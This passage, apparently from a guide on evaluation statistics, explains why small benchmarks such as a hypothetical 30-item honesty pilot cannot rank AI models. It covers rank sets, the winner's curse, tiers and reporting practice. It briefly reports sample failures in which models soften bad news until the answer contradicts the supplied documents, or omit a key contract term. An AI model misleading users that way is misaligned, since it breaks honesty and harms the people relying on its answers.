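The p-value for A against D is 0.11. She can work out the best possible result for each of the other five pairs from the totals alone. A lead is strongest evidence when every discordant item favours the leader. In that case, the number of discordant items equals the lead, and the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2) to the power of the lead:

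| Pair | Lead in items | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| B over D | 4 | 0.125 |
| A over C | 3 | 0.25 |
| C over D | 3 | 0.25 |
| A over B | 2 | 0.50 |
| B over C | 1 | 1.00 |

No arrangement of the answers could bring any of these five below 0.125. The less conservative mid-p test gives 0.07 for A against D and at least 0.06 for B against D, so no pair is resolved even without the correction. Each model's rank set therefore includes every rank from first (1 + 0) to fourth (4 − 0).

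She could have predicted this from the totals. With six comparisons, no two models can be separated unless one leads by at least eight items. A lead of eight is enough only if the trailing model got no item right that the leader got wrong, which gives a p-value of 0.0078. The largest lead in the pilot is six.

### Ranks on other subjects and prompts

A rank set also depends on what the evaluator treats as a unit of evidence. In a second paper, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) reanalysed the results of 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They sampled 100 questions from each subject and used data from 100 wordings of the prompt.

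An analysis that treated each of a model's 570,000 answers as a separate unit clearly distinguished the models. A second analysis used the 57 subjects as units, and its rank intervals overlapped, so any of three models could be fourth from the top. The models' average scores were the same in both analyses, but the second had more uncertainty because it estimated generalised accuracy, which here means accuracy on new subjects. Using the 100 prompt wordings as units gave results much like the first analysis, so the choice of subject mattered more than the choice of wording.

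The corresponding units in the honesty pilot are the six scenarios. If the evaluator records only which of two models did better in each scenario, the lowest possible p-value is 0.03, which is above Holm's first threshold of 0.0083. With six scenarios and four models, this comparison therefore cannot find a statistically significant difference between any two models.

Large tests can have the opposite problem of detecting differences too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether a lead exceeds a margin set in advance, such as 2 percentage points, rather than zero.

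#### Predicting a rank on a new task

A model's average rank can also hide how much its rank varies between tasks. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini predict where a model would rank on a task it has not attempted. They build a rank set for each existing task. The prediction interval runs from one of the lowest lower ends of these sets to one of the highest upper ends. If the new task comes from the same population as the old ones, the interval has a guaranteed minimum coverage.

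The guarantee needs many tasks. With N tasks, the error rate allowed at the second step has to be at least 2/(N + 1), or the interval will contain every rank. With six scenarios the minimum is 2/7, or 29%, and a rate of 5% needs at least 39 scenarios. The error rate of the original rank sets is added to this. Neuhof and Benjamini illustrated the method with 44 models that make predictions from tables of data. Even with 51 datasets, they used an error rate of 50% for the second step and 5% for the first, so the guaranteed coverage of those intervals is only 45%, although the true coverage may be higher.

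#### A different order for long prompts

Sometimes the order changes in a predictable way. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, let each model's quality depend on the prompt. They used about 55,000 comparisons in which people chose between two models' responses. The probability that people prefer model j to model i on a prompt with features x is

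1 / (1 + e^(−(θⱼ(x) − θᵢ(x))))

where θ(x) = β₀ + βx. The number β₀ describes a model's general quality, and β describes how that quality changes with a feature such as the prompt's length.

For five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, the estimated order changed as prompts became longer. The rank sets for GPT-4-1106 and Vicuna-7b were narrow for short prompts and widened with length, until the data no longer supported an order among several of the models. The straight-line formula makes some reversals inevitable, because any two lines with different slopes cross somewhere. A crossing at a length that few prompts reach is therefore weak evidence of a real reversal. Avelar Menendez and colleagues note that their framework also allows more flexible curves.

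The method can return a partial order, which ranks some pairs of models and leaves others unranked. For the honesty models, the natural feature to use would be the part of the test, since A did better in Part 1 and B in Part 2. But 15 items per part are too few to establish either difference once the analysis accounts for comparing all the pairs.

### The winner's curse

The top-ranked model's score also tends to overestimate its true pass rate. Suppose four models each have a true pass rate of 70% and take 30 items, with independent errors. Each score has a standard error of 8.4 points, and the highest of the four would average 78.4%, about one standard error above the true rate. This overestimate is called the winner's curse, and it arises because luck helps determine which model comes first.

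The same calculation gives an expected score for every place in the table:

| Place | Average score if all four models are truly at 70% | Honesty pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 78% | 80% |
| 2nd | 73% | 73% |
| 3rd | 68% | 70% |
| 4th | 61% | 60% |

The pilot's results look very much like those of four identical models. They don't show that the models are identical, because four models with true differences of several points could easily produce the same table. The calculation is also simplified. The models in the honesty evaluation share the same items, so their errors are partly correlated, which makes the expected spread a little smaller than calculated, while the shared scenarios make it larger.

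In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the winner's curse, which is how much the published top score overstates the winner's true score, on 14 public benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random sample of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models on that sample, and compared the winner's score on the sample with its score on the full benchmark. Their estimate is the average excess, scaled down because the samples were smaller than the full benchmarks.

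The method was checked by splitting each benchmark in half, choosing the winner on one half and scoring it again on the other. Averaged over the benchmarks, the size of the error in the winner's score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73 after the correction. In simulations with known true scores, the average error fell from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error on a single simulated benchmark fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55. The correction removes most of the bias on average, but it can't recover the true score of a particular winner.

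The overestimate shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. In the example with four equal models, it would be about 4 points with 120 tasks and 2 points with 480.

#### Tiers on public leaderboards

The same samples give each model an interval of plausible ranks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues use 80% intervals, which contain at least 80% of the ranks a model received across the samples. They group models into tiers by working down the leaderboard. A model joins the current tier if its interval shares at least one rank with the interval of every model already there. Otherwise it starts a new tier.

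| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected top score | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| LiveBench (instruction following) | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| WildBench (requests from real users) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

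On Tau2 Airline, the benchmark closest in size to the honesty pilot, five of the seven models share the leading tier. More tasks usually help separate models, but the size of the gaps between them also matters. Tau2 Telecom has a single leader with only 114 tasks, while WildBench's 988 tasks aren't enough to separate its top two models.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, two models tied for first in the February 2026 results. Each ranked first in about 30% of the samples, and the third-placed model in 26%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points.

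Tiers depend on the confidence level chosen. The leading tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 models with 80% intervals, 15 with 90% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals. The order of two models in different tiers may also be uncertain, because a model starts a new tier if no single rank lies within its interval and those of all the current tier's members, even when its interval overlaps with some of theirs.

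The intervals also aren't guaranteed to contain a model's true rank 80% of the time. When some models in Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations were truly equal, intervals from a bootstrap method contained the true ranks only about 66% of the time. Resampling treats the observed gaps as real, so it understates how easily equal models could change places. To reduce this problem, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues draw fewer tasks in each resample than the benchmark contains. They prove that their tiers become correct as the number of tasks grows, but 50 tasks may be too few for that result to apply.

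### A benchmark that orders some of its models

Evaluators can sometimes establish part of a ranking. *CESBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 380 expert-written items about the security of cryptography in physical devices. Overall scores ranged from 54.4% to 83.6%. After Holm's correction, 37 of the 55 pairs of models still differed significantly.

The top five models scored between 80.2% and 83.6%, and no two of them differed significantly. All five scored significantly higher than MiniMax-M2.5, which came sixth with 73.4%. The data therefore support the claim that MiniMax-M2.5 ranks sixth or lower on items like these, but not that GLM-5.2, which had the highest score, ranks first.

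This much was possible with CESBench because it has far more items than the honesty pilot and because some of the models' scores are far apart. Even so, the 95% interval for each overall score extends about 3 to 5 points on either side. The overall score gives equal weight to four types of task, so the 41 coding tasks together count as much as the 209 multiple-choice questions. A lucky result on one coding task therefore moves the overall score about five times as much as a lucky result on one multiple-choice question.

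The order of the top five models also depends on the type of task. GPT-5.6-Luna had the highest score for diagnosing engineering problems but came fourth overall, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest score for code but came fifth. The order of the five stayed the same when Zhou and colleagues weighted all items equally, but the gaps between the models' scores are still no larger than chance could produce.

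The resolved pairs also have limits, because each model answered each item only once and one AI model graded the open-ended answers. Zhou and colleagues checked that grader against a second model and a human. They found no trend between the grader's bias and the models' scores, but they could have missed leniency towards one particular model.

### Choosing a model without a ranking

A company that needs a model this month has to choose before the ranking is resolved, while any of the four honesty models could be first. If the models cost the same and the company has no other information, choosing A is sensible because no other model has a higher total. But A may not be the best model, and the company should not expect it to keep its 20-point lead over D.

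Suppose experience with similar tests suggests that the true scores of such models vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 points. With a standard error of 8.4 points, only about a quarter of the difference between a model's score and the average is likely to be real:

5² / (5² + 8.4²) = 0.26

The best estimate for A then falls from 80% to about 73%, and the estimate for D rises from 60% to about 68%. The company should expect A to beat D by about 5 points and B by less than 2. If B is cheaper or faster, it may well be the better purchase.

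Avelar Menendez and colleagues recommend a similar approach to decisions. A buyer acts on a difference only if the data support it, which avoids the cost of switching models for an apparent lead that may be noise. The buyer can also test the two or three cheapest candidates on its own tasks, which would be more relevant than the 30 honesty items.

Unlike a buyer, who knows its own prices and uses and bears the consequences of a mistake, someone who publishes a ranking has to support a claim for readers whose needs she doesn't know. Some of those readers will care more about Part 2 than Part 1.

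### The probability of being best

A Bayesian analysis can put the uncertainty into a single number that buyers understand. If every true pass rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible beforehand and the items are independent, A has a little over a 60% chance of being the best of the four. This is useful information, and it is more honest than a bare first place. But the figure depends heavily on the assumptions:

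| Assumption about true scores | Assumption about items | Chance that A is best |
|---|---|---|
| Any rate equally plausible | Independent | Just over 60% |
| Models differ by about 5 points (standard deviation) | Independent | 45% |
| Models differ by about 5 points (standard deviation) | Shared scenarios, standard error 12.4 points | 35% |

Without data, each of the four models would have a 25% chance. The pilot therefore raises A's chance by 10 to 40 percentage points, depending mostly on what the evaluator believed before she ran it.

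Chandra and Xie warn that Bayesian rank sets can contain the true rank much less often than their stated probability. With enough data, Bayesian and conventional intervals for an average score usually agree closely, but the mathematical result behind that agreement does not extend to ranks, which take only whole-number values. The usual priors also rule out exact ties, so the analysis always assumes that one model is truly best.

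GLM-5.2 came first in 69% of the resamples that Zhou and colleagues drew from CESBench, but that doesn't mean it has a 69% chance of being the best model. If an evaluator tested just two models of exactly equal ability on a large set of items, there would be about a 60% chance that one of them would lead in at least 69% of the resamples.

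## Reporting results that describe models without ordering them

The evaluator can't tell from the honesty pilot which of the four models is best, but her 120 graded responses are still worth publishing. Other evaluators can learn from the items that didn't work, and users can learn what each model did. Her report needs to give them this information without suggesting a ranking that the data don't support.

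### What to include

The report should open with the purpose and status of the test. If the word "pilot" appears only in the introduction, it will be lost when someone copies a score into a spreadsheet. A name such as "Honesty Pilot 0.1" would include the status whenever someone cites a score by the test's name.

Shared databases may not keep that information for her. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) designed a standard record for evaluation results after reviewing 52 papers on good practice. Their framework includes pilots in what should be documented, but the record itself leaves them to linked documents, such as a preregistration. They didn't want to ask evaluators for details that rarely appear in published results, because that burden had discouraged people from using earlier templates.

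The definition of honesty comes next, along with what it leaves out, such as honesty over long conversations. The test conditions follow: the exact version of each model, the dates of the runs, the harness, the prompt, and settings such as temperature and the limit on response length. Reuel and colleagues checked over 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had reported the same result, the outside evaluators had filled in 16.6% of these details and the developers 0.0%. The check used a shared repository, so it may count a setting as missing when the developer published it elsewhere.

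Missing details can also make it unclear what a score measures. The same team traces a claimed GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" to accuracy on the advanced mathematics questions in a version called MATH-500.

The evaluator should then give the numbers of items, scenarios and runs, and print counts beside percentages, because "80.0%" alone suggests a precision the pilot doesn't have. Readers who see "24 of 30" can tell that one item is worth 3.3 points. Within each part, one item is worth 6.7 points.

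An interval needs a note saying what it covers. For example, the note could read: "95% Wilson intervals for the pass rate on similar items. They allow for the choice of items, variation between runs, and an assumed correlation of 0.3 between items in the same scenario. They do not cover the wording of the instructions, errors the graders share, or differences between these items and real conversations."

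Results by part come next, along with typical failures, which are often more informative than scores. In work described by Princeton University, researchers had a language model check transcripts from τ-bench, the customer service test, against a list of rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models, which accuracy alone would not have revealed. In October 2026, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described a similar finding from DualChem, a test with 600 chemistry questions. Scale AI ran about 30 models on it and found that they usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could have a harmful use. People working on safeguards can act on that finding without a ranking of the models.

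The evaluator should choose her examples by a stated rule, such as a random draw from each model's failures. If she picks the most striking ones, readers may judge a model by a single odd response. Finally, she lists the claims the data can't support, taken from the plan she wrote before the pilot.

### The league table rewritten

With most of the technical details in an appendix, the main text could begin like this. The entries for C and D would follow the same pattern.

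> Honesty Pilot 0.1 tried out 30 draft items on four models. Part 1 asks direct questions whose answers the user won't like, and Part 2 tests whether a model volunteers something the user needs to know. Each model attempted each item once, and people graded every response. Model B passed 22 of 30 items: 9 of 15 in Part 1 and 13 of 15 in Part 2. Its pass rate on similar items could plausibly be from 47% to 90%. In one failure, it softened bad news about a late delivery until its answer contradicted the supplied documents. Model A passed 24 of 30 items: 14 of 15 in Part 1 and 10 of 15 in Part 2. Its pass rate on similar items could plausibly be from 54% to 93%. In one failure, it summarised a rental contract without mentioning that the landlord could raise the rent mid-year. The pilot does not show that any model is more honest than another, or that any two are equally honest.

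A description of a single model can also go beyond the evidence. The results don't establish that A is better at answering direct questions than at volunteering information. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.17 for the difference between A's results on the two parts, and 0.21 for the opposite pattern in B. Both tests treat the items as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is if items in the same scenario tend to pass or fail together. The counts belong in the report, but for now the patterns are only ideas to test with new items.

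Small changes of wording can decide whether a sentence goes beyond the evidence:

| Overclaims | Stays within the evidence |
|---|---|
| Model A is the most honest of the four. | Model A passed 24 of 30 pilot items. |
| Model A beats model D by 20 points. | A passed six more items than D, which does not settle which is better. |
| Models A and B are equally honest. | The pilot cannot tell whether A and B differ in honesty. |
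| Model D is dishonest 40% of the time. | Model D failed 12 of 30 items written to test honesty. |
| Model B struggles with direct questions. | Model B failed 6 of 15 direct questions, in one attempt at each. |

Words such as "leads", "trails" and "outperforms" imply a ranking even if no table ranks the models. The word "only" in "D passed only 18" does too, unless the report explains what a good result would be.

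### Choosing a format

Listing models alphabetically is usually an easy way to avoid ranking them, but it doesn't work here because the evaluator's letters for the models happen to run from the highest score to the lowest. She can list the models in random order and state that the order is random. Colouring good scores green and bad ones red would suggest a ranking again.

Giving each model its own profile keeps the scores apart and leaves room for examples. It also makes the report longer, and readers may not notice a failure that several models share. A separate section on common failures solves the second problem.

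If the evaluator leaves out the overall score, she doesn't have to choose weights for the two parts, which would decide whether A or B comes first. But readers can still add 14 and 10 themselves, and a developer tracking changes to its own product may want the total. If she reports the total, she should state the weights.

Hiding the models' names, as MLCommons did with its pilot safety benchmark, prevents readers from ranking the products, but it also prevents users from acting on the results and outsiders from checking them. An evaluator could instead tell each developer privately which results are its own, so that the developer can look for faults in the test, and publish the names after that check.

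#### How tiers become ranks again

If the evaluator bases tiers on the models' rank sets, all four models share one tier because each could hold any rank. Tiers ignore small gaps, but to create a second one she would have to choose a cutoff that doesn't come from the rank sets.

Suppose she calls 70% or more "high" and anything lower "moderate". A, B and C are then high and D is moderate, but C scored exactly 70%. If C always passes 17 of the items and passes each of another eight half the time, as in the earlier example, it would be rated moderate in 36% of reruns of the same 30 items.

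Readers can also turn tiers into ranks. A buyer may reject D as "second tier", although the data don't show that C is better. Someone who combines several tests may average the tier numbers. A model in tiers 1, 1 and 2 then scores 1.33, a model in tiers 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.67, and the resulting ranking shows none of the original uncertainty.

#### Comparing each model with a requirement

The evaluator could instead compare each model with a fixed requirement, such as a pass rate of 90%. Depending on where the interval lies, the evaluator can conclude that the model meets the requirement, that it falls short, or that there is too little data to tell.

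A 30-item test can show that a model falls short of a 90% requirement but not that it meets it, because even a perfect score has a Wilson interval that starts at 89%. After the adjustment for shared scenarios, the intervals for C and D end at 88% and 81%, so both models fall short on items like these.

B is labeled "falls short" because the upper end of its interval is just below 90%, while A is labeled "not settled" because its interval extends to 93%. The pilot doesn't establish that A is better than B, but these labels would become another two-tier ranking if they were reported without the intervals beside them.

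She also needs a reason for choosing 90%, and she has to choose that figure before she sees the scores. If she bases it on human performance, that baseline should itself be statistically robust, according to the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A few volunteers answering 30 questions would therefore not be enough.

### A paper that lists its own gaps

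Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, are unusually open about what they have not measured. Their test puts the same question to a model in different ways, for example by asking what experts think and then what the model itself thinks. It measures how far the model moves from reporting views to stating one. They ran eight models on 104 items in five wordings and combined three measures of the shift, with a bonus for consistency, into one score:

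| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 0.784–0.849 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 0.782 | 0.750–0.822 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.781 | 0.749–0.820 |
| GLM-5 | 0.690 | 0.663–0.743 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.619 | 0.520–0.742 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0.612 | 0.530–0.684 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.502 | 0.418–0.589 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.399 | 0.339–0.457 |

Liu and Ren list design flaws separately from uncertainty they have not yet quantified. They don't know how often their two AI graders agree with people or with each other. They collected one response per prompt, so their intervals leave out variation between runs. The intervals also treat the consistency measure as exact. They conclude that the true uncertainty is greater than their table shows. They add that a higher score isn't always better, since a medical assistant, for example, shouldn't volunteer personal opinions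 about drug interactions.

Given this list, the order of the top three is unreliable, and Liu and Ren don't claim a winner. They report, among other design flaws, that one of the three measures compares the wrong pair of prompts, and they suggest recalculating that measure or reporting it separately. Leaving it out, with the rest of the formula unchanged, moves Gemma-3-27B from third to first and DeepSeek-V3.2 from first to third.

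They do defend two boundaries, between third and fourth place and between sixth and seventh, because they say the intervals on either side don't overlap. At the first boundary, the intervals are 0.006 apart. Non-overlap is a stricter test than necessary, and the difference between Gemma-3-27B and GLM-5 is about 3.4 standard errors if their errors are independent. That exceeds the threshold of about 3.1 needed after correcting for all 28 pairs of models. But the difference would fall below that threshold if the unmeasured sources of uncertainty made the standard error a tenth larger.

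At the second boundary, the intervals do overlap, since Claude-Haiku-4.5's starts at 0.530 and Qwen3-Next-80B's ends at 0.589. The two scores differ by about 1.9 standard errors, which would not be significant even if this were the only comparison. Comparing the models item by item might give a clearer answer.

A broader division of the models has better support. Each of the top four models is at least 3.9 standard errors above each of the bottom two, and the same models stay in those groups under every combined scoring rule that Liu and Ren tried. Even this division depends on the unchecked graders. One grader is from Google's Gemini family and could favour the three tested models that are also Google's. Liu and Ren point out that Gemini-3.1-Pro came last, which is some evidence against favouritism, but Gemma-3-27B, also from Google, is among the top three.

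Readers can work all this out from the published components and limitations. The table would have been less misleading if it had grouped the top three as a tie instead of numbering them.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance recommends reporting much of the same information, but it doesn't specify when an evaluator may rank models. NIST published AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, in January 2026. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, qualifying claims, and not generalising beyond what the benchmark covers.

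The draft also suggests considering item-level results alongside totals, as Princeton University notes in its comment, and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Item-level results are particularly useful because readers can't make paired comparisons from totals alone. Princeton also wants evaluators to report how much results on each task vary between runs, and not to present a single run as proof of reliable ability. An evaluator could do all of this and still rank the models in a table with error bars.

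The NIST centre responsible for the draft is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026 it asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about testing how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

The international network's guidance, from July 2026, accepts comparing models as a legitimate purpose, but it does not cover how to interpret results or how to test the way models tend to behave, which would include the honesty test. Its most relevant advice is that grading should always be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the goal is to find each model's best performance. The evaluator therefore has to report which approach she took. If she tuned the prompts separately for each model, a model's rank may partly reflect how much effort she spent on its prompts.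 The network asks evaluators to record every such change, the reason for it and its effect.

According to the same document, Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity (the result is right for the test conditions), external validity (it carries over to real use) and reproducibility. A developer could show all three for one model without comparing it with any other.

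The network has been more restrained in its joint testing exercises than its guidance requires. The 2024 mathematics test used one model, so there was nothing to rank, and Seah and colleagues withheld the models' names in the later exercise on agents. Those choices suited exercises meant to improve testing methods, but would not suit a test meant to help people choose a product.

### If readers rank the models anyway

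An evaluator can't stop people from ranking four models by their totals, so she has good reason to discuss the comparison openly. If she doesn't, readers will compare the totals without allowing for chance. She can tell them that the largest gap is six items, and that four equally good models with independent errors would produce a gap at least that large in about 40% of such pilots. Her report will then contradict any ranking that someone else publishes from the totals.

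A named profile showing that Model D failed 12 of 30 items, with examples of the failures, is more specific criticism than last place in a ranking, and harder to dismiss. This is the reply to a more serious objection, that refusing to compare models protects weak developers. Model D's developer would probably be glad to avoid last place, but last place in a pilot is poor evidence of weakness, because any ranking without ties puts one model last even if all of them are equally good.

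The objection is right that a company could call a test "only a pilot" when its model does badly and publish the ranking when it does well. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks they examined had results from only one party, so readers often have nothing to check a company's account against. Evaluators should decide on the reporting format before seeing the scores and publish results for every model they planned to include. They should also report any serious failure, such as an agent leaking private data, whether or not other models did the same.

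Readers may also skip caveats. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), by The Box Commons, a group that wants independent safety credentials for AI agents, argues that the draft's advice on qualified claims overlooks non-technical readers. It says insurers already use evaluation results to price coverage for companies that operate AI systems, and that some readers may not understand confidence intervals.

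It is best to state a result's limits in the claim itself. "Passed 24 of 30 pilot items" keeps most of its meaning when quoted alone, while "80% honest" depends on a footnote. A plain warning can also reach readers. NIST's *FAQs* for a new testing programme caution that results on its few tasks may not carry over to new ones, and that NIST doesn't endorse any product it tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* repeated both points. One article is weak evidence that readers will notice such warnings, but it shows that a journalist may include a short, plain warning in a summary.

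### When a test can compare models

That programme is the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data their developers have never seen. Unlike most pilots, it is meant to compare models. NIST (2026) plans a public leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores with measures of uncertainty. The table sets the honesty pilot and AITE's launch in July 2026 against the conditions a test should meet before anyone uses it to compare models:

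| Condition | Honesty pilot | AITE at launch |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator planned the comparison, and the smallest gap that matters, in advance | No | Comparison planned, but the road map gives no smallest gap |
| Evidence supports the construct, and any weights have a stated reason | Not yet | Narrow tasks, with a warning against generalising |
| Items are final and new to the models | Items are provisional | Blind data |
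| Conditions are the same, or differ for a stated reason | Yes | Common data, metrics and scoring |
| The evaluator has checked grading errors for each model | People graded every response | The road map does not discuss errors in the answer keys |
| There are enough items, and the analysis covers differences between models and the number of pairs | No | Large tests, but the road map does not specify the analysis |
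| The order survives reasonable changes to weights, prompts and harness | No, B leads if Part 2 counts double | Only one model, so no order to check |

AITE began with three tests and results from a single model, listed only as "Example Model 1". NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum devices, 10,000 on identifying genetic variants and 3,000 on recognising public emergencies in images. If two models disagreed on 10% of the genetic trials and the trials were independent, about 7,800 trials would give an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point gap in error rates, so 10,000 should be enough. The effective number of trials could be much smaller if many of the images in the genetic test come from the same genome.

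The emergency test uses a detection cost function, which is typically a weighted sum of missed events and false alarms, with the weights chosen by the evaluator. Suppose one model misses 10% of events and raises a false alarm on 2% of other images, while a second misses 4% and raises false alarms on 6%. With equal weights, the second model does better because its total is 10 and the first model's is 12. If false alarms count twice as much as misses, the first does better, with a total of 14 against 16. The leaderboard should therefore show both error rates beside the combined score.

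NIST says AITE's first phase is a chance to practise working with outside partners on developing tests and testing their models, so the phase is a pilot of the programme itself. During it, NIST could publish each model's results on each test and wait to rank the models until it has uncertainty intervals for the differences between them. Later, it may be able to say which of two models reads genetic images more accurately. It would have much less reason to average scores across the three tests, because few users need one model to tune quantum devices, check genetic variants and spot emergencies.
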